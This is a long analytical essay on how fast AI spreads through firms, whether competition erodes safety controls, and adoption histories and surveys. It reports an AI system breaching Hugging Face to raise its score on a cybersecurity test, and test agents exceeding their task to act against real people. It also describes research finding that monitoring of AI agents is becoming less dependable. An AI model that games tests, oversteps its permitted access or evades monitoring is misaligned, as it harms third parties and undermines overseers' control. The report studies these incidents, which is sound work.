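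Many controls also pay for themselves. A shadow test that finds a fault before launch can save a firm from lawsuits and lost customers. But such savings may come late. Suppose skipping a control creates a 1 percent chance each year of a ruinous accident. After ten years, about 90 of every 100 firms that skip it will have had no accident, and they will have saved its cost every year. Alchian warned that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the "venturesome and lucky" instead of the careful. A fair test would compare similar firms with and without the same control for long enough to include rare accidents, because a short study would make the control look like a waste of money.

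Even a profitable difference between firms may not last, because firms imitate one another, and careful firms might copy lax ones. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for governance. An interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* said that without AI tools "we will be behind". Christensen and his colleagues found that some incumbents survived disruption by setting up separate units free to adopt their own processes. A bank could use such a unit to avoid both its old software and its risk committee.

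Lax firms can also copy careful ones. An AI-native firm that wants banks as customers has to pass their security and compliance checks, so it may acquire controls as it grows. For safety, the direction of imitation matters more than whether the difference between firms persists. Competition spreads controls if lax firms copy careful ones, but if careful firms copy lax ones, controls could disappear faster than they would through market selection. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years and record the controls they add and drop.

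Christensen's theory gives this view the least support on how quickly business moves between firms. He and his co-authors note that mainstream retailers still ran traditional department stores more than fifty years after the first discount department store opened. They say complete replacement "may take decades", because keeping the old model for another year is usually more profitable than writing off its assets. Regulators can act much sooner, as NHS England did on note-writing AI.

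AI might shorten the process, since a firm can add agents faster than a retailer can build shops. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, leading AI companies expect an early lead to compound once their models help build the next ones. But a clinic or lender that buys its AI from such a company does not get that advantage, because its competitors can buy the same model. For an ordinary industry, the relevant evidence is the growth gap (the difference in yearly growth rate between AI-native firms and incumbents) compared with the time regulators take to respond.

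How much liability deters a lax firm depends partly on whether the firm can pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a firm saves £1 million a year by skipping a safety review, which creates a 10 percent yearly chance of causing £20 million of harm. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, skipping the review would cost it £2 million a year on average, so it would keep the review. But a firm with only £5 million of assets can lose at most £5 million, or £500,000 a year on average, so skipping the review is still profitable. Firms with too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause are called judgment-proof, and new firms are more likely to be judgment-proof than large incumbents.

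The law still restrains firms in some ways. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), company directors who delegate decisions to AI must keep some discretion to overrule it. But the paper predicts less need for their oversight as machines get better than people at more tasks, including monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that most initiatives to manage the risks of general-purpose AI remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning some practices into law.

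Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of meatpacking, mining and aviation are the best reason to doubt that lax firms will escape punishment indefinitely. Researchers could test whether lax firms escape it now by comparing what such firms save by omitting a control with what they lose through fines, damages, higher insurance premiums and customers leaving.

### Incidental frictions and protective controls

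Much of the case for this view concerns incidental frictions. Christensen writes about existing customers and profit models, Crampton about productivity, and Amodei about traditional companies that are slow to adopt technology. Even if all three are right, that does not show that firms gain by dropping protective controls.

Suppose an incumbent has 90 percent of an industry's business, and old software and slow purchasing prevent it from growing. Two AI-native firms have 5 percent each. One conducts the same safety review as the incumbent and grows by 28 percent a year. The other has no review and grows by 30 percent. After ten years, the incumbent has about 41 percent of the business, the AI-native firm with the review has 27 percent, and the one without it has 32 percent. The incumbent has lost more than half its share because of its software and purchasing, not its review. The review slows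 the growth of the AI-native firm that conducts it by only two percentage points a year.

If both AI-native firms had kept the review, it would still cover the whole industry. If neither had, and both had grown by 30 percent, about 60 percent of the business would now go without it. Even a control that costs very little can therefore disappear, because the firms that win for other reasons never had it, much like the travellers in Alchian's example who happened to be on the road with petrol.

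The success of AI-native firms against incumbents is therefore poor evidence of how much controls slow a firm's growth. A better comparison is between AI-native firms with and without a given control. It also matters how many AI-native firms start with the control, because that determines how common it remains as they grow. In the example, a law requiring every firm to carry out the review would cut the lax firm's growth from 30 to 28 percent a year, and both AI-native firms would still overtake the incumbent.

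## The case that the delay falls in the wrong places

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the frictions of ordinary businesses to last, while writers who stress competition expect new firms to get around them. A third view is that these frictions do little for safety even if they last, because they delay the wrong people. The NHS hospitals that installed a tool for finding spinal fractures took at least 17 months to analyse a first scan with it. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, and an attacker doesn't need a committee's approval. The hospitals' delay may even add to the danger if it also holds up their defences.

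### Who adopts first

The AI Futures Project's scenario depends on early use by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The frictions that slow adoption in hospitals hardly apply to AI companies. They don't have to buy the model, the people who built it can connect it to the company's software, and the company can mostly approve its use on its own.

The group's evidence on governments and armed forces is thinner. The group cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed in 2025 with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than the group's scenario assumed. But an employee who uses AI every day may be drafting routine letters, and a contract does not show what the military does with the models. The group argues that hours of use are a poor guide to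 importance, because an official could get a whole tariff policy from one session with a chatbot. Some journalists suspected that this had happened with the US tariffs of 2025, but the government denied it.

The evidence on AI companies is better. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI now writes most of the major AI companies' code, although four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line. In April 2026, Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still had to approve the code. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people who write code or manage developers, and on average they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed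 in 2025. The figures cover different periods, and Sonar's includes code that AI only assisted, so they give at best a rough idea of how far ahead AI companies are.

Even when AI writes most of the code, research does not necessarily become much faster. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually strong score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

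Both findings can be true. Suppose people spend 30 days of a 100-day research project writing code and the other 70 choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take 70 days. Research would be a little over 40 percent faster, or less if people had to check the code.

Both sides of the debate had expected something like this. In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* forecasters. *AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. The two sides agreed that when AI automates one part of AI research, something else becomes the bottleneck, so research accelerates but not dramatically. They expected this to hold until AI can do virtually everything top humans can, which they call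 "strong AGI". They disagree about how soon that will be and whether laboratories can reach it on their own.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks after the October report. In an interview published on 29 November, he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because AI's help could have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed, or that help could have grown quickly during the autumn. Google may also be releasing models more often without improving them any faster. Kavukcuoglu's remark is less precise than the October report, but that report relies on Google's own index.

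Outside researchers cannot easily settle the matter. The evaluation organisation METR tests public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) concludes that AI could "not yet" automate the institute. Epoch's work differs from an AI laboratory's, but the result suggests that a research organisation can adopt the newest models immediately and still need its staff.

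### Harm before anyone buys the product

Early use inside laboratories matters for safety even if it does not speed up research, because things can go wrong there. In July 2026 an AI system, acting autonomously, breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

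The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes an incident of its own in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It gave AI agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they had the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

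These incidents happened without any hospital or bank adopting anything, so they are a problem for the claim that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is deployment, whoever does it, and that AISI could have restricted the connection. But then the controls that matter are those of laboratories and testing bodies, and slow purchasing by a hospital does not help.

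Laws could add such controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require AI companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also require them to admit "embedded evaluators", outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee. Both requirements would place protective controls on users who currently face few incidental frictions.

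### Whether laboratories still depend on slow adopters

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bottlenecks outside AI companies limit the building of powerful AI as well as its deployment. In the joint statement, they say that building strong AGI would require a feedback loop with the real world. A laboratory can check within minutes whether a program runs, but to find out whether its model treats patients well, it needs patients, doctors willing to use the model, and time to see the results.

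If they are right, frictions in ordinary organisations also slow AI companies. Suppose a company can improve its medical model only by studying a year of use in hospitals, and each hospital takes 17 months to install a new version. Each round of improvement then takes 29 months, even if AI does all of the company's own research in a day.

The AI Futures Project doubts that AI will always need so much practice. Self-driving cars took two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group attributes the difference to data efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example, and sees no reason why future AI should not improve on today's level. It adds that ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day to learn from. Patients and doctors already use chatbots, so an AI company may not have to wait for hospitals to adopt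 its product.

This dispute depends on how much a model needs to learn from the specific work it will do. Researchers could test this by comparing progress on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming, with progress on tasks that need long trials with people. If models improve about equally fast at both without such trials, slow adoption by hospitals does little to slow the laboratories. If they improve much faster at tasks that a computer can check, Narayanan and Kapoor's bottleneck is real, but it would not protect against dangers that depend mainly on skill with computers, such as cyberattacks.

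In the guide, however, Narayanan and Kapoor say their case on safety rests primarily on control without alignment, and less on these bottlenecks. Alignment means training AI to behave in line with people's values, and control means limiting the harm an AI system can do even if that training has failed. They think control does not require scientific breakthroughs. Their opponents accept control for weaker systems but expect it to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

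The two sides still agree about use inside AI companies more than their titles suggest. In the statement Asterisk published, they all say that alignment is unsolved and that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including technology companies. They also agree that a rapid rise in capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. A hospital committee, an insurer or a medical regulator can examine an AI product only once somebody offers it for sale, so if the most capable models work inside the companies that built them, outsiders depend on what those companies disclose.

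### How delay holds back defence

The same joint statement gives a reason to want less friction. It says that the diffusion of AI into the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can learn to use AI against cyberattacks and other threats that AI makes worse. It explicitly does not recommend "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible".

Two security flaws in PHP in October 2026 show how friction can affect defence. PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, and the flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Security researchers reported the flaws to PHP's developers after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

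AI may have helped the researchers find the flaws, but people had missed an earlier chance to fix the problem. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit two critical PHP flaws four days before the developers released patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that word of the flaws then leaked a day before the planned announcement. The developers released the patches on 21 October, and mass activity by attackers began shortly afterwards, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). A patch can help attackers, who can compare the old code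 with the new to find the flaw.

Meanwhile, according to InfoQ, website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had been installed correctly. Many servers were running outdated versions. The official patches covered release series 8.2 to 8.5, so operators with anything older had to upgrade or find a fix elsewhere. By 26 October, researchers had disclosed another major bug, and PHP's developers did not plan an emergency patch for it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had attacked targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network linked to the US government.

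Most of the friction that slowed the operators was incidental, such as not knowing what software a server runs, which protects nobody. The case concerns software updates, not AI adoption, but it shows that finding flaws faster is of limited use if installing the fixes is still slow. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks applied to defence. AI can speed up the search for flaws without speeding up the thousands of separate organisations that have to act on what it finds.

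Some protective controls can also slow defence. Suppose a hospital tests every software update for two weeks in case it disrupts patient care. If attackers usually need three months to exploit a newly published flaw, the test adds little risk. If they need one day, the same test leaves the hospital exposed for 13 days. A sensible hospital would then shorten the test for urgent patches but keep its full review for a new agent that orders treatments.

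How much time defenders have also depends on how soon attackers can get capable AI. AISI found that the recent open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2026 was similar, at six to seven months, according to Mantell and Stewart.

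If a hospital started installing an AI security tool the day a new closed model came out and took 17 months, as the fastest spinal-fracture project did, attackers could have a comparable open model for at least the last ten of those months. The comparison is rough, because a security tool makes no medical decisions and might need fewer approvals. Defenders can also benefit without every organisation adopting AI, since a few researchers can find a flaw and a few maintainers can fix it for everyone who uses the software. Slow-moving organisations would then gain more from automatic updates than from buying their own AI system.

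### Whether anyone has used the time

Delay helps safety only if people use the extra time. Incidental frictions are unplanned, so usually no one is responsible for using the time they create. PHP's maintainers had two years and still released an emergency patch.

A deliberate delay can come with a list of things to do before it ends. After its agents acted against real people, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests and committed to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests in real time and reassess the design of the tests and their environments before resuming them. On 1 October, less than two months after it reported the incident in August, the institute announced that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. Safety has improved in the sense that AISI completed specific safeguards, but whether there will be fewer incidents depends on how agents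 behave in later tests.

Anthropic has tried something similar on a larger scale. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", and that they must use the extra time wisely. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related work.

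The delay will probably postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a median estimate of two to three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic has delayed one training run but not the research for later ones, and its researchers can keep developing better methods with the models they already have.

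The estimate of two to three days measures how much later the danger arrives and leaves out how much safety work gets done. If 100 people spent those six weeks on alignment and security, they would do 600 person-weeks of work, which would take one person more than 11 years. Much of that work could be finished before the new model exists. Moving the staff may therefore do more for safety than the delay itself, and Anthropic could have moved them without delaying anything.

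Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This adds friction where the AI Futures Project found none. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout a rapid takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the 14-day period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

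Both estimates are short because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock point out that researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock estimate that 60 days would delay superintelligence by about four months, far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. Larsen and Dean (2026) say in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that limiting the computing power companies spend on improving capabilities might gain a year, which governments should use to put more durable policies in place.

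Critics think these measures are far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he writes that Amodei is in effect offering to slow down to 85. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He and Amodei disagree partly about how much safety work remains. Six weeks is a useful contribution if that work needs a few months, but barely matters if it needs ten years.

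Longer delays put a company at a competitive disadvantage. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Altman has said that companies may have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. But a company that slows down alone risks falling behind, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's good practices. He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in it. This is his own account of a process that benefits Anthropic, and he does not claim that it removes commercial pressure.

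Governments have also started to use some of the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete federal action in the United States by May 2026. In September the White House and leading AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but it is too early to know how much they will find or what companies will do about it.

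Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, was sceptical about how companies had used earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that they needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, "which still seem to be missing". Anthropic's later transfer of staff partly addresses his criticism by committing effort, but it does not yet show that the controls exist.

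Meanwhile, one of the main controls on AI, monitoring, is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on monitoring to keep AI under control whether or not its developers have solved alignment. Slow adopters also cannot assume that waiting makes AI safer to use. A hospital that takes two years to approve an agent may benefit from clearer rules and better tests, but if it then installs the newest model, that model may be harder to monitor than the one it first considered.

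## How long adoption takes, in history and with AI

Slow adoption gives safety work more time only while a risky use is still rare, so the benefit depends on how long the use stays rare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay, partly because factories took decades to reorganise around electric power. The AI Futures Project points to the doctors and lawyers who quickly started using chatbots. Both views can be right, because people can start using a technology long before their organisations depend on it.

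### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David studied why electricity took so long to transform American factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) retells and extends that study. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Factories at first kept the shafts and belts and added electric motors to turn them. In this system, known as group drive, each motor turned one section of shafting to drive a group of machines.

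In the 1920s many firms switched to unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed overhead shafts or walls strong enough to support them. Managers could put the machines on a single floor, in the order that materials passed through them, and could change one department without shutting down the whole plant. Most of the benefit came from this new layout, which required a new building.

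In *Power in manufacturing*, Atack and Bateman list the horsepower of American factory equipment. The last column gives electric motors' share of the total.

| Year | All equipment (thousand horsepower) | Electric motors (thousand horsepower) | Electric share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 5,939 | 15 | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 9,811 | 475 | 5% |
| 1909 | 18,062 | 4,582 | 25% |
| 1919 | 28,397 | 15,612 | 55% |
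| 1929 | 41,122 | 33,844 | 82% |

Electric motors took about 30 years to go from almost nothing to more than half of factory power. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old steam factory costs $90 per batch of goods to run. A new electric one costs $70 per batch to run, plus $30 to pay for the building. The owner of the steam factory keeps it, because $90 is less than $100. Someone without a factory has to pay for a building either way, so they choose electricity.

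Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its price fell substantially after 1914–17, as large regional power stations replaced generators inside factories. Factories bought the power for less than half of their motor capacity in 1914 and for nearly two thirds of it in 1929. Electricity companies largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped this shift by making it easier to raise money for regional networks.

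Productivity then rose quickly. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown by less than 1 percent a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year. Devine (1983) reports a similar increase in the growth of output per hour of work, from 1.3 percent a year before 1919 to 3.1 percent after. Electricity was not the only cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices within a decade. David and Wright argue that this led firms to hire more carefully and keep workers longer.

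Redesigning factories around electricity, and benefiting from the redesign, took the longest. Factories were using electricity well before then, and it already supplied a quarter of their power in 1909, a decade before the surge in productivity began. Because harm can begin with ordinary use, the history of electrification supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will transform the economy slowly better than it supports a forecast that the dangers will arrive slowly.

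Many firms now use AI much as factories used group drive, by adding a chatbot to a procedure designed for people. They have a reason to wait while their old software still works, as factory owners did while their old factories still worked. This reason is probably weaker for AI than it was for motors, because a bank can usually change how it processes loans without putting up a new building.

### Adoption lags across countries

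*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimates the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003.

Records of first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn infer the date from the shape of later growth. Leaving out their adjustments for income, the method fits this equation to each country's use of a technology:

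log of use = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

Here t is the year, v is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag, so t − v − D is the number of years since the technology arrived. The term a measures how heavily the country uses the technology, and b measures steady growth. The last term makes growth fast at first and slower later. If c is 1, this term doubles use between the first and second years after arrival but adds only 2 percent between the fiftieth and fifty-first. A country where growth is still slowing sharply must therefore have adopted the technology recently.

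For steam and motor ships, this method dates adoption in the United States to 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. The dates for Argentina, Japan and Nigeria are 1868, 1901 and 1959. The average lag across all technologies and countries was 47 years, or 45 in the published version, Comin and Hobijn (2010). These averages leave out about a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. In 394 cases, the estimate implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

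Comin and Hobijn found that countries' adoption lags shortened by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers. This cannot continue indefinitely. The internet, dated to 1983 in their data, had a six-year lag, so at that rate the lag would reach zero for a technology invented around 1997.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Solar power and electric cars are more recent than electricity but had lags of 56 and 37 years, so digital technologies seem to spread quickly because they are digital, not merely because they are new.

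The shortest lags are also short partly because the data end in 2023. Countries got 4G only after 2009, so no 4G lag longer than 14 years could appear. The 4G data count people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it.

None of these figures predicts how long a hospital in a rich country will take to trust an AI agent, because the averages include many poor countries and measure the time until a technology arrives in a country, not until most firms there use it. For AI, that lag is close to zero wherever people can open a chatbot in a browser.

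### First use and depth of use

A technology can reach a country early and still be little used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that over two centuries the adoption lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich ones, while the gap in how intensively they used the technologies widened. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones. For the internet, the figure is about 44 percent, despite its short adoption lag. Mobile networks are an exception, and developing economies use 4G more intensively than advanced ones.

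The same distinction applies to firms. A hospital that lets its marketing staff draft leaflets with a chatbot has adopted AI, and so has one where an AI agent orders tests. A survey that records only whether a firm uses AI counts both hospitals equally, so the share of firms using AI can rise for years before it becomes common for agents to do work like ordering tests.

### How many firms use AI

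The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. It sends its survey to a different group of 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so each business receives it once every 12 weeks. The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026).

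In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes jumped to about 18 percent. A firm that used AI to write advertisements, but not to make what it sold, could now answer yes. Because the question changed, the two series are not comparable, and the jump does not show that adoption nearly doubled in a few weeks. Allen calculates that the measured rate rose by 159 percent in manufacturing but 47 percent in professional services, perhaps because manufacturers used AI more in their offices than in production.

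Some observers had long thought the old figure too low. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that 46.6 percent of businesses were using AI in January 2026. Ramp sells software for managing company spending and bases this estimate on spending records, so the figure may not represent businesses in general. The old question was still better for safety purposes in one way, because it asked about a firm's main work, so a clinic that used AI only to advertise for receptionists should have answered no.

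Since the change, adoption has grown steadily and then faster. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* puts the rate between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied, a consultancy, includes later releases in its table of the Bureau's results, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 19.5 percent in early May and 24.6 percent in early October, a gain of about 2 percentage points in the first five and a half months and about 5 in the next five.

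The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October, when it began calling AI "Super Intelligence" in its question after the president ordered federal agencies to use that name (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The Bureau still explains in the question that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name has had no obvious effect so far.

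If the pace from May to October continued, half of US firms would use AI in about two years. At the slower average pace since November 2025, it would take about three. Electric motors' share of factory horsepower rose by about 3 percentage points a year in their fastest decade, while the share of firms using AI has recently risen at an annual rate of about 12 points. But the Census counts firms that use any AI at all. The AI equivalent of the horsepower figure would be the share of work that AI does, which must be much lower than 25 percent.

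### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher figures for roughly the same period. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, reports the 18 percent figure and also weights it by employment, so a firm with 1,000 workers counts a hundred times as much as a firm with 10. Allen compares the Census survey with one of individual workers and one of senior executives. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

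| Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US firms (Census) | Firms using AI in any business function | 18% |
| US firms (Census) | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| US workers | Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Executives in four countries | Firms using AI | 69% |
| US executives | Labour force at firms using AI | 78% |

The figures can differ and all be correct because they count different things. Suppose an economy has 95 firms with 5 workers each and 5 firms with 300 each. If 15 of the small firms and 4 of the large ones use AI, 19 percent of firms are users, and those firms employ 65 percent of all workers. If half of their employees use AI themselves, a survey of workers would put adoption at 32 percent.

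Allen thinks the gap is probably due mainly to such differences in what the surveys count and whom they sample. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18 to 32 percent, still 46 points below the 78 percent that the US executives report, so most of the gap must have another cause.

Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, since about a tenth of Census respondents answer that they do not know. Executives may also exaggerate, because they are now under pressure to show that they use AI. Census respondents may think the survey asks only about substantial use, as the original question was meant to. The Census supplement received some 117,000 responses, but only about 10 percent of the businesses contacted replied, and firms that answer government surveys may differ from those that do not.

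The surveys agree much more closely on how deeply AI is used. In the survey of US workers, only 12 percent used generative AI every day in November 2025. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' study used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than American factories gained in an average year of the 1920s.

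### Large firms, old firms and new firms

Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if incumbents were simply slow and new firms fast. Willison averaged six Census surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI. The rate fell with size to 21.1 percent among firms with five to nine employees, then rose slightly to 23.3 percent among the smallest. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Many large firms have evidently started using AI despite their committees and old software.

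Part of this pattern arises because a large firm has more employees and departments, any one of which might give it a reason to answer yes to the question. If each employee independently had a 1 percent chance of introducing AI, a firm of 10 people would have about a 10 percent chance of using it and a firm of 250 would have a 92 percent chance, even though the larger firm's employees were no keener on AI. Allen makes a similar point and adds that the effect on a large firm's business may be smaller.

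Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among larger firms but lower use among older ones. JPMorganChase found that newer small businesses were more likely to pay for AI from the start and took it up faster. Ten percent of those founded in 2025 had paid for an AI service within six months. Incumbents are usually both large, which is associated with higher use, and old, which is associated with lower use. The Census figures by size show that large firms are not slow to start using AI, but they don't show whether young firms go on to use it for more of their work.

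### Use that employers have not approved

Official adoption figures would understate the speed of AI's spread if many employees used it without permission. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 that found a good deal of such use, but many employers had not yet bought AI tools then. The more recent Census supplement, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026 and has a much larger sample, found that employees used AI in their work in 23 percent of firms, while only 18 percent of firms used it in a business function. At least 5 percent of firms therefore had employees using AI when the firm itself had not adopted it. However, the person who answered for the firm knew about this use, so it was not hidden, and the firm may have approved of it.

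A comparison between surveys suggests that firms miss more than this. Firms that report any employee using AI make up 41 percent of employment, and in the survey of workers, 41 percent said they used generative AI at work. If both figures were right and the surveys covered the same people, almost every employee of those firms would have to use it, which is very unlikely. The Census survey leaves out farms and government, but this probably explains only part of the discrepancy. Many firms must have employees whose AI use the person answering for the firm did not know about or did not think worth reporting.

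Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives report such high rates of AI use. If 78 percent of the labour force works at firms that use AI, the 41 percent of workers who use it could all have permission. Any estimate of unofficial use therefore depends on which survey is more accurate. Even a perfect comparison would not show whether employers had forbidden the use or failed to notice it.

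Unofficial use also shortens the delay for some risks more than others, because most people can avoid the frictions on asking AI for advice more easily than the frictions on letting it act autonomously. Doctors can consult a chatbot on their own, but they would normally need the IT department's help before an agent could order tests in the hospital's system. Employees who already control important systems, such as programmers, can let agents do more without getting permission.

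### What developers' revenue adds

Spending is a better sign of heavy use than survey answers about whether a firm uses AI. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026), which draws on a securities filing. The share of US firms using AI rose only about 1.4-fold from November 2025 to October 2026. New customers alone are therefore unlikely to explain the growth, and existing customers must have been spending much more, unless Anthropic took most of its new business from other developers.

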